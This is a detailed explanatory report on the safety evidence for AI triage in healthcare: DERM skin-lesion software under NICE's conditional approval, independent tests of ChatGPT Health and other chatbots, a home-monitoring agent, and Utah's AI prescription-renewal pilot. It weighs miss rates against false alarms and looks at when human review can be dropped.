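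NICE's external assessors used other data, from an Edge Health evaluation, to estimate that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, a second read raises this to about 98%. The value of this gain depends on how much dermatologist time the second read takes. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that dropping the second read saves about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 for every 10,000 urgent referrals.

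If DERM can assess 7,500 of those 10,000 patients and 6% of them, or 450, have cancer, it would miss about 22 cancers alone and about nine with a second read. The second read would find about 13 more cancers, and each additional cancer found would require roughly 70 appointments and £4,500. In the two-hospital study, 55% of cancers were basal cell carcinomas. If the same is true of the cancers that DERM misses, the second read would require about 150 appointments for each more dangerous cancer it finds.

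Stanciuc reports that DERM now catches about 98% of cancers, according to the company's own monitoring. If reviewers still caught three-fifths of the cancers DERM missed, they would find only about five more per 10,000 referrals. Each extra cancer found would take about 170 appointments and cost about £11,000.

If dermatologists spent those 900 appointments on other urgent referrals, they would diagnose 54 cancers at a rate of 6%. Comparing only the number of cancers diagnosed somewhat undervalues the second read, because most patients in the queue would still be diagnosed, but later, while a patient wrongly discharged by software may not return until the cancer has grown. The second read prevents a much longer delay for a few patients but makes many others wait longer.

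Long waits also harm patients. Skin Analytics told NICE that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are in the routine queue, where patients may wait up to 12 months. Dropping the second read could prevent more harm than it caused if dermatologists used the time saved to see those patients sooner. NICE wasn't sure that dermatologists would have the time. Many people whom DERM discharges from the urgent queue have another skin condition that needs treatment, and they may join the routine queue instead.

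A second read also keeps much of the time saving. Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI* gives a processing time of 5 minutes for DERM with a second read, 10 for teledermatology alone and 20 for an in-person appointment.

### Is DERM as good as a dermatologist?

NICE considered two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists:

| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Compared with teledermatology** | | |
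| Sensitivity for cancer | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Specificity | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| **Compared with examination in person** | | |
| Sensitivity for cancer | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| Specificity | 45.0% | 77.4% |

The confidence intervals for sensitivity overlapped in both studies, and NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. But neither study tested for equivalence, which requires a margin fixed in advance, as in the Swedish mammography trial. In the first comparison, DERM missed 6% of cancers and the dermatologists missed 3%. That study was too small to show whether DERM really misses twice as many.

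Equal sensitivity wouldn't make the two services equally safe either, because a dermatologist still reviews the patients DERM refers and can wrongly discharge some of them. If DERM refers 95 of 100 cancers and the dermatologist catches 95% of those, the service finds about 90. A dermatologist who reviewed everyone would find 95. The difference would be smaller if DERM and the dermatologist tended to miss the same cancers, or if a melanoma label made the dermatologist check more carefully. DERM may therefore have to be more sensitive than a dermatologist for its service to miss no more cancers than teledermatology.

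### From more research to conditional approval

NICE's draft guidance *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024) called for more research, including studies comparing the software with and without a professional's review.

In NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document*, NHS England objected that teledermatology uses the same scarce dermatologists as clinics do, so only automated AI could really reduce their workload. One respondent thought further research would be costly and potentially unethical, because it would delay a useful technology. Researchers at the University of Birmingham agreed that NICE needed more evidence, but thought hospitals could gather much of it while using the software.

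The dispute then went to a resolution panel, which hears complaints that NICE has broken its own procedures. The panel found that the committee hadn't followed the framework for early assessments. Under this framework, a committee considers whether the likely benefits justify using a technology while evidence accumulates, and whether the NHS can manage the risks in the meantime. The panel decided that the committee would have recommended DERM if it had followed the framework, and NICE changed its recommendation.

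When listing DERM's benefits, the panel said the committee had found that it would not miss more cancers than a dermatologist. The committee had said only that the evidence suggested this, and that equal sensitivity was uncertain because neither study had tested for it. The approval therefore rests partly on a firmer claim than the studies support.

NICE published the conditional approval on 1 May 2025. Under NICE's *Recommendations*, hospitals can use DERM for three years while the company behind it, Skin Analytics, gathers evidence, and someone must monitor its performance regularly. NICE can withdraw the approval if the company doesn't keep to the conditions. The recommendations don't set a maximum miss rate. Skin Analytics says that it is responsible for gathering the evidence and that hospitals take part only if they agree to.

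NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", but it doesn't define confidence with a number. A short period of second reads can show whether staff take clear photographs and apply the exclusions correctly, but one hospital would see too few missed cancers to measure the miss rate. Thomas and colleagues had suggested a firmer rule, under which the software must meet its sensitivity targets for at least six months at two or more sites before anyone removes the second read.

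### Evidence from 2026

In February 2026, NICE's external assessors, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, published their full report, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*. They found a pooled sensitivity for cancer of 96.1% and a specificity of 65.4%. They estimate that DERM might let hospitals discharge about half of patients without a dermatologist, while missing a small number of cancers. But they consider its effect on patient care uncertain and call for more studies that compare it directly with existing services. Most of their evidence predates NICE's decision.

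Savings may also differ between hospitals. In an evaluation summarised by NIHR ARC KSS, a regional research body, two sites had higher costs and worse health effects in the economic model, while two others had lower costs.

Skin Analytics expects the South East rollout, a much larger test, to free about 27,000 appointments a year. In the company's monitoring data, DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out cancer. If each freed appointment represents one patient discharged by DERM, about 135 people a year would go home with an undiagnosed skin cancer. Dermatologists would have missed some of these cancers too. NICE asked for a comparison with how many they would miss, which the company can't make by monitoring its own software.

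### Too few cancers in black and brown skin

NICE and NHS England make an exception for people with black or brown skin. Throughout the three years, if DERM clears them, a clinician must check the decision.

The reason is a lack of data. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for only 94 lesions in the two darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. One was a cancer and two were pre-cancers, and DERM referred all three. Its sensitivity for cancer in this group was therefore 100%, based on one patient. DERM cleared 39 of the 88 benign lesions.

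More recent company data also show no missed cancers in this group, but NICE still considered the numbers too small. Larger totals may not help much. Skin Analytics says DERM has found more than 25,000 cancers, but if these follow the national pattern, fewer than 125 were in Black and Asian patients, divided among several diseases and versions of the software. If DERM missed half of them, its overall sensitivity would barely change.

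The exception adds little burden because it affects only about 2–4% of patients, according to Skin Analytics. But it may protect these patients less than a second read protects others. The company told NICE that clinicians are also less accurate when judging lesions on darker skin. Hospitals can apply the exception only if staff record skin type, and staff in Birmingham hadn't recorded it for 63% of the lesions that the first version assessed.

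In people with darker skin, melanoma is most likely to appear on the palms, on the soles or under the nails. DERM does not assess lesions in these places, so patients who have them should go straight to a dermatologist. This avoids errors where the software has the least data, but it means that people with darker skin benefit less from the faster service.

### What patients think of losing the human check

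The lay members of NICE's committee preferred in-person examinations, which they considered more thorough. A dermatologist who sees the patient can look at the rest of the skin and may find a cancer that nobody photographed, although clinical experts told the committee that dermatologists rarely have time for this now. The lay members were especially worried about software that works without a professional's review, because a missed skin cancer can kill.

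People who had used the service were more positive. Evaluators interviewed 21 people who had been offered DERM at four sites. Those interviewed were highly satisfied, mainly because of the speed. Some accepted the software because a professional would check its decision, so their satisfaction may not carry over to autonomous use. Walton and colleagues found "substantial resistance" among patients and clinicians to using AI without any assessment by a dermatologist.

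Whether patients prefer AI depends partly on the alternative they are offered. Medical Device Network's *Poll finds NHS patients would rather be assessed by AI than wait* describes a survey of 268 patients at Chelsea and Westminster, who favoured the software over a wait of weeks. Skin Analytics helped to run the poll. Patients who prefer AI to a long wait might still prefer a prompt appointment with a dermatologist to either.

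A larger study asked more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and family doctors to choose between hypothetical AI tools that differed in accuracy, cost, setting and the range of skin tones used to test them (University of Bristol, *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe*, 2026). All three groups cared most about avoiding missed cancers, and the doctors cared about this more than the others did. Participants also preferred tools that a clinician uses in a surgery, so that they could still talk to a person. The study concerned family doctors' surgeries, where cancer is rarer than among urgent referrals, but similar choices could help set a cost ratio for hospitals too.

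NHS England recommends that hospitals obtain informed consent before DERM analyses a patient's pictures. Patients can therefore refuse the software, which few people can do when a call handler uses a program to assess how urgent their case is. To choose sensibly, patients would need to know DERM's miss rate, a dermatologist's miss rate and how long they would wait for each. The lay members also feared that people discharged by software alone might not trust the result and would go back to their family doctor. If many of them got a second urgent referral, dermatologists would still have to see them.

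## Chatbots and language-model agents that judge urgency

NICE took nine months to move from its draft guidance on DERM to a conditional approval, and DERM assesses only patients whom a doctor has already referred. Anyone can use a chatbot without a referral, and more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health, according to figures from its maker, OpenAI, in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). When one of them asks whether a pain can wait until Monday, the reply is a triage decision that no clinician checks. Nobody set a maximum miss rate before people began to rely on these replies.

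### The ChatGPT Health test

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can use a person's medical records and fitness data. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York began to test it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls their work the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. They gave ChatGPT Health each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a relative or friend had played the symptoms down, and whether something such as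 a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. The underlying model is listed in the study's log as GPT-5-mini with thinking.

Each prompt asked for one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers from published guidelines, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, a supplement to the study, gives the example of a patient whose arm has twice gone numb for 15 minutes. The patient can safely see a specialist the next day if a rapid clinic has a place, and should otherwise go to an emergency department, but a chatbot can't check whether a place is available.

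For the 30 vignettes with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale:

| Correct advice | Responses | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

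Newspapers and medical journals repeated the figure in the bottom row, that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure represents 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two illnesses. These were diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin, and a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The asthma patient was a 36-year-old who had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned an early sign of failing breathing but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

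A peer reviewer was concerned that the main claim rested on only four emergency vignettes. The researchers then tested the chatbot on a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling the six illnesses gives a miss rate of 17%. The miss rate that users face depends on how often they have each illness, so neither 52% nor 17% measures it. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 experimental conditions rarely changed the answer, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 separate tests.

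One condition, a remark that played the symptoms down, did have a clear effect. In vignettes with two acceptable answers, it raised the share of responses that shifted to another level from 3.3% to 13.3%. According to the abstract, most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was only 21 of 40. The remark seems to have reduced the stability of the advice more than its urgency. In the more serious vignettes with one correct answer, Ramaswamy and colleagues found slightly less under-triage with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that chance could explain. Under-triage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for others, which could also be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a large difference.

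The chatbot's safeguard for suicidal users, a message with a crisis line's number, was also erratic. For one patient who had described a method, the message appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also contained test results.

### Did the exam format cause the misses?

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model, according to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors. The prompts did read like exam questions, with instructions to use only the information in the message, pick one letter, and answer even if the chatbot would normally ask a question first.

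In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested how much this format matters. They first wrote their own version of the asthma case and asked each model about it 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department four times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 0 and 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended the emergency department every time in both formats. In an early version of the paper, the researchers concluded from such results that natural conversation corrects the models' triage failures.

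The team then repeated the test with the original 60 vignettes, and the result reversed. They used six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The emergencies in the last column are the four vignettes that the 52% figure is based on.

| Format | Accuracy on all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answered with a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
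| Original wording, answered in free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style of writing, answered in free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style of writing, answered with a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The free-text formats, which are closest to ordinary use, had the most under-triage. The team withdrew its general claim about natural conversation but still argues that the format produces much of the error. In the patient-style format, every free-text answer that counted as a miss fell only one level short. A typical one told the patient with diabetes to check their blood sugar, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't take one. The four-level scale has no step between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the models under test, also scored the free-text answers, and they often placed this advice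 at the less urgent level.

The correct answers are also open to dispute. A physician checked a sample of the free-text answers without seeing the scores. When the vignette gave only symptoms, the physician thought 24 to 48 hours was appropriate for the asthma patient. The physician's view fell within the official range for only six of the 15 contested answers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues had answered part of this criticism during peer review. They chose the letters because someone would have had to interpret free text, and they conceded that the format might suppress the hedged advice a chatbot normally gives. They tried only one style of prompt. But they argued that their complete summaries were a best case, because real users leave things out. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, describes evidence for this in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji,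 MD, SFHM*. In another study, a language model gave accurate triage advice when tested alone, but its accuracy fell sharply when real people supplied the information, partly because they left out details or misread its replies.

So the 52% is not a stable property of language models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia, and their results don't show that chatbots are safe. When the models wrote as they normally do, half of their answers on these emergencies did not plainly tell the patient to go to hospital immediately. A conditional answer may do little harm to someone who checks their blood sugar and goes to hospital that evening, but someone who reads only the first line and goes to bed could die. Neither study measured what readers do next.

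### Which way the errors go

A larger test found the same effect of format in more models. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, combined five public collections of cases, including questions that patients had posted on Reddit, and scored 12 models on 527 with a clear answer. The models first chose a letter and then, separately, replied as they would in conversation, and GPT-4.1 judged how urgent the reply sounded. These are four of the 12:

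| | Letter: too urgent | Letter: not urgent enough | Conversation: too urgent | Conversation: not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 28.6% |

All 12 models under-triaged more in conversation than when they chose a lettered answer. In emergencies they often began with less urgent advice, such as contacting a doctor, and put the reasons to go to hospital further down.

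Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model when choosing letters, at 85.3%, against 79.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But per 1,000 cases, Gemini made 46 fewer under-triage errors and 105 more over-triage errors, so it did less harm if an under-triage error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as an over-triage error. Most people would probably say it is, and prefer the less accurate model. However, half of these cases were emergencies, which are much rarer among real users, so in practice the ratio would have to be higher for Gemini to be the better choice.

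In psychiatry, by contrast, nearly all the errors overstated the urgency. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave 112 vignettes to models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4. The models made 763 over-triage errors and 23 under-triage errors. They missed 5.5% of emergencies, each time by advising the person to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. In some of these cases, the model identified severe deterioration but underrated the urgency because the person had no active suicidal intent.

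If a miss is more than 33 times as bad as a false alarm, the 23 misses did more harm than the 763 false alarms. The models that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to over-triage the most. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the models ranked the cases in much the same order of urgency and differed mainly in their thresholds between levels. Adjusting the thresholds for each model improved its accuracy without making it miss more emergencies. Much of the error therefore comes from the thresholds, which a company could adjust once it had decided how bad each kind of error is.

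OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for doctors, also did better than ChatGPT Health on the 960 prompts from the Mount Sinai test. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that it under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, all of them in vignettes without measurements. It over-triaged 68.0% of the patients who could have stayed at home, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT Health. Remarks that played down symptoms had no detectable effect. The emergencies were the same two illnesses, so the result is weak evidence of how OpenEvidence would handle other illnesses.

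Companies replace their models every few months, and the newest models tested in AcuityBench, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, already have successors. Those successors may be better at triage, but newer models don't always improve on older ones. In the psychiatric study, the share of emergencies caught was 7.1 percentage points higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for Claude Sonnet 4, but 3.6 points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

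### Weighing the harm of bad advice

Most of these tests count errors without measuring how much harm each would do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that grades errors by severity. It uses 100 cases based on questions that family doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, the team listed dozens of actions a doctor might take, 4,249 across all cases, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, is a severe error. Ratings of 8 and 2 mark moderate errors, and 7 and 3 mild ones. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians considered it severe.

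By this measure, individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a crucial test. Omissions were scored strictly, since advice that a model implied but didn't state often counted as missing.

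Comparing a model with doing nothing is fair when the patient can't get a doctor's advice, but it is too generous to the model when they would otherwise have rung a nurse. The physicians also rated only medical harm to the patient, ignoring costs and effects on the health system. If a model sends someone to an emergency department unnecessarily, NOHARM can count the risks of the tests they have there, but not the longer wait for other patients. Its weights therefore supply only part of a cost ratio for triage, omitting these delays, which grow as departments fill up. Most of the cases were puzzling problems of low urgency, so a good score doesn't show that a model would recognise an emergency.

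### An agent that watches patients at home

A language model can also judge urgency without anyone asking it. AnsibleHealth, an American company that monitors people with chronic illnesses at home, built an agent called Sentinel on Claude Opus 4.6. When a patient's blood pressure, blood oxygen or weight reading arrives, the agent searches their records and assigns one of four urgency levels, from no action to contact within an hour. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's own test of Sentinel, which used past readings and so affected nobody's care.

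Three of six clinicians rated each of 500 readings. The researchers used the majority rating as the reference standard and dropped 33 readings on which all three clinicians gave different ratings. Of the remaining 467, Sentinel over-triaged 22.5% and under-triaged 8.1%. It caught 23 of 24 emergencies. When it judged that a reading needed no action within a day, the clinicians disagreed with it about one time in 27.

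Kim and colleagues also compared each clinician with the other two who had rated the same readings, whenever those two agreed. By this measure, the clinicians caught 24 of 40 emergencies and Sentinel caught 39. But each clinician faced only five to nine emergencies, and some readings counted more than once. The clinicians worked from a prepared summary, while Sentinel could search the whole record. Sentinel also called emergencies far more readily, and the majority agreed with only 23 of its 56 emergency ratings.

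Of the 105 readings that Sentinel over-triaged, it rated 17 at least two levels above the majority. Two physicians re-judged those 17 to check whether the ratings were really mistakes. Working separately, one fully supported Sentinel's rating in seven cases and the other in 11. After discussion, they agreed that the rating was justified in 11 cases and debatable in six, and that none was clearly over-triage. But both had read Sentinel's reasoning before deciding, which could have swayed them. The review also covered only over-triage. Experts who reviewed the 38 under-triaged readings in the same way might have excused some of those errors or found others more serious than the scores indicate.

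The most useful comparison is with a much simpler alternative, a set of fixed limits that raises an alert whenever a reading crosses one:

| | Sentinel | Fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needing action within a day that it missed | 12 of 104 | 2 of 104 |
| False alarms | 52 | 148 |
| Accuracy on whether to act within a day | 86.3% | 67.9% |

The fixed limits miss 10 fewer readings than Sentinel and raise 96 more false alarms. Sentinel is far more accurate, but the fixed limits do less harm if a missed reading is more than about ten times as bad as a needless alert. Kim and colleagues reply that too many alerts are self-defeating, and they blame excessive alerts for the failure of earlier trials of home monitoring in heart failure. The figures partly support this, because if busy staff overlooked just one in ten of the genuine alerts from the fixed limits, patients would be no better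 protected than with Sentinel.

### Does a model know when to hand over?

If a program could identify its own doubtful cases, it could refer them to a person, as the X-ray software does with any film it can't confidently call normal. The simplest way to find those cases is to ask the model how sure it is, which Ramaswamy and colleagues did in every prompt. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and that gap came mostly from some vignettes being easier than others. Within a vignette, confidence didn't predict which answers were wrong. In the psychiatric study, 95.6% of the confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies, so referring low-confidence cases to a person would have caught none of them.

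Another method is to ask the same question several times and send the case to a clinician if the answers differ. Sentinel gave the same level in all five runs for 83 of 100 readings, so the other 17 would have gone to a clinician. But this method doesn't catch errors that a model repeats. When Weilnhammer and colleagues sent each message to the chatbots again, the ratings were nearly identical, so repetition would have revealed few of the misses. In AcuityBench, emergency physicians disagreed widely about 217 further cases. The models' repeated answers to these cases generally varied less than the physicians' ratings, so agreement between runs made the cases look clearer than they were.

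OpenEvidence declined to choose an urgency level without more information in 65 of 960 responses. All 65 were for patients whose cases included no measurements and who should have been told to stay at home or see a doctor within weeks. It chose a level in every emergency, including the ones it missed.

Asking the user a question may work better than refusing. Of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 37% contained a direct question and 60% made the advice depend on something the model didn't know. In a real conversation the user could reply, which might make the advice correct. The team considers a test with scripted replies the most important experiment still missing from this research.

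A consumer chatbot also can't pass a doubtful case to a clinician who is already at work, as hospital software can with a radiologist or dermatologist. It can only tell the user to see a doctor, which is the same as escalating. This creates extra work for whichever service the user then contacts, and that service does not set the chatbot's threshold.

Even with good confidence scores, someone would still have to decide how much error to allow. Suppose a chatbot tells people whether they have an emergency, but answers only the 5,000 it is surest about, 100 of whom do have one. The company promises that no more than 5% of these answers will be wrong. A chatbot that told all 5,000 they were fine would miss every emergency and still keep the promise, because only 2% of its answers would be wrong. Another chatbot could catch all 100 emergencies but send in 250 healthy people, which would put it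 right at the 5% limit. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the first chatbot does 40 times as much harm as the second.

Applying the 5% limit only to people told that they have no emergency wouldn't help much. It would allow one in 20 of them to have an emergency, though only one in 50 of all users has one. The limit also ignores the 5,000 people who got no definite answer. If the chatbot tells them all to see a doctor urgently, 4,900 will do so needlessly.

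### One error, repeated for every user

In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health gave the asthma patient the same wrong level of urgency in 28 of 32 responses, whatever the patient's race, sex or insurance. Each day, 40 million people ask ChatGPT about their health. If one in 10,000 of them had a similar asthma attack, a chatbot with the error rate in the test would tell 3,500 people a day to wait for a doctor's appointment.

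Nurses at Kaiser also missed about a third of the patients who needed critical treatment, but different nurses make different mistakes. One might underestimate asthma, another might miss strokes, and a third might be tired that evening. If one nurse rates a patient too low, the next nurse to walk through the waiting room may catch the mistake. If two nurses each missed 34% of such patients independently, both would miss only 12%. The true share is higher because some patients are hard for everyone to assess, but the second look still helps. A chatbot that is asked the same question again will probably give the same answer.

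Trying another company's chatbot may not help either. On the version of the asthma case that gave only symptoms, the six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose the emergency department in only four of 12 attempts with the original prompt. For medical advice in general, however, Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed answers from their own company's models, as long as a strong model gave the final answer.

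The harm-weighted total is the same whether 100 misses are scattered or identical, but the people affected may not see the two as equally bad. If a model's misses are concentrated among people with asthma, that group would be better off with nurses even if the model made fewer errors overall. Concentration also makes the model's average performance harder to measure. A study of 1,000 nurses averages out their individual weaknesses, but asking one model about the same two illnesses 1,000 times reveals almost nothing about how it would handle a third. A reliable test therefore needs many different emergencies more than it needs many responses.

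False alarms can also increase suddenly. If an update changed one in 1,000 of 40 million daily replies from "stay at home" to "go to the emergency department", up to 40,000 more people a day would arrive at hospitals without warning.

One advantage of a shared error is that a company can correct it for everyone at once. Training thousands of nurses to take breathless patients more seriously takes years, and the effect can fade, as it seems to have done among Ontario's paramedics. But someone has to notice the error first. An emergency department may learn within hours that it underestimated how urgently a patient in its waiting room needed care, whereas a chatbot's maker may never learn what happened to a user who closed the app. An update can also introduce new errors just as quickly. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their main test and a test of four extra emergencies less than three weeks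 apart, but could not be sure that both used the same version of the model.

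## Prescription renewals in Utah: removing the doctor after a fixed number of cases

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose language-model program renews prescriptions. Doctors at first check every decision before the patient gets the prescription, later check each one afterward, and finally check only a sample. This approach is more gradual than the one taken with chatbots, whose advice nobody checks before the user acts on it.

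A renewal is a triage decision because the software either approves it or sends the patient to a doctor. Approving a drug that has become unsafe for the patient is a miss, and sending someone to a doctor needlessly is a false alarm. False alarms can also be dangerous, because someone who takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat could have a stroke if they run out while waiting for a doctor.

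State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those restrictions, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### How the program handles a request

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, sets out the steps for renewing a prescription. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The program then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.

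Otherwise the system asks what the drug is for, how well it works, and whether the patient has since had side effects, developed new illnesses or allergies, or started other medicines. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including asthma inhalers, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The list still includes the diabetes drug metformin, although the same memorandum gives kidney tests as an example of information that matters when renewing it.

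In May 2026 the office proposed tighter rules for the riskier drugs:

- Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, should come off the list.
- Before renewing any of three drugs that prevent clots, the program should ask about bleeding, interacting medicines and planned procedures, and any "yes" should send the patient to a doctor.
- The program should never renew a short course of steroids by itself.
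- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

Under these rules, wrongly renewing a blood thinner is a worse error than wrongly renewing an allergy tablet, whereas a single agreement rate for all 192 drugs counts both errors equally.

### When the doctors step back

Under the signed agreement, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients in total, before each prescription goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards. In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Medical Economics (2026) and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* described the first phase differently, reporting that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

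The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes, so reviewing 250 renewals per class would cover 2,250 renewals. Only five of the 192 drugs prevent clots. If patients asked for every drug equally often, the first 250 renewals overall would include six or seven for those five.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, which would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000. That conflicts with the agreement and with a letter the state sent in April 2026, which describes phase two as clinician review soon after each prescription is issued. The office's director can amend the plan in writing.

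### A count without an error rate

Doctronic must report how often the software approves requests, how often doctors agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The agreement calls these measures benchmarks but sets no target for any of them. It fixes only the number of patients. Under the state's April letter, Doctronic must also show "consistent safety" before phase two, but the letter sets no figure for that either.

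Utah did set numbers for two other companies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published the conditions under which Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health's program writes first prescriptions for acne, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of its terms.

| | Doctor reviews before the prescription goes out | Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Required to move on |
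|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | No figure |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events, written state approval |

### The first five months

The state published results for Doctronic's first five months in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then looked at the disputed cases, and in 97% of all recommended renewals at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. Doctors judged 31% of the clinical escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, the first doctors'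 judgements work out roughly like this, if all the escalations were clinical:

| | Doctor content to renew | Doctor wanted more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software recommended renewal** | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| **Software escalated** | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| **Total** | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

If the first doctor's view is the reference standard, the software missed 65 (25%) of the 258 cases that needed more attention. If only the 22 renewals that neither doctor accepted count as misses, the miss rate is about 10%. Both rates are compatible with the headline figures of 91% and 97% because most requests are easy.

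Doctronic's results would not have met Legion's first condition, since even the more generous figure of 97% is below 98%. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies may count requests for more information differently.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Suppose a change made the system approve all 87 requests it had escalated needlessly, but also 10 of the 193 it had escalated with good reason. The change would reduce total harm only if a wrong approval were less than about nine times as bad as a needless escalation. "For a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome," the state office wrote, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

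### What agreement with a doctor shows about harm

The doctors who reviewed these cases work with Doctronic, so they had a reason to be lenient. They also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about dizziness, the doctor wouldn't know the patient had been fainting and would agree with its decision.

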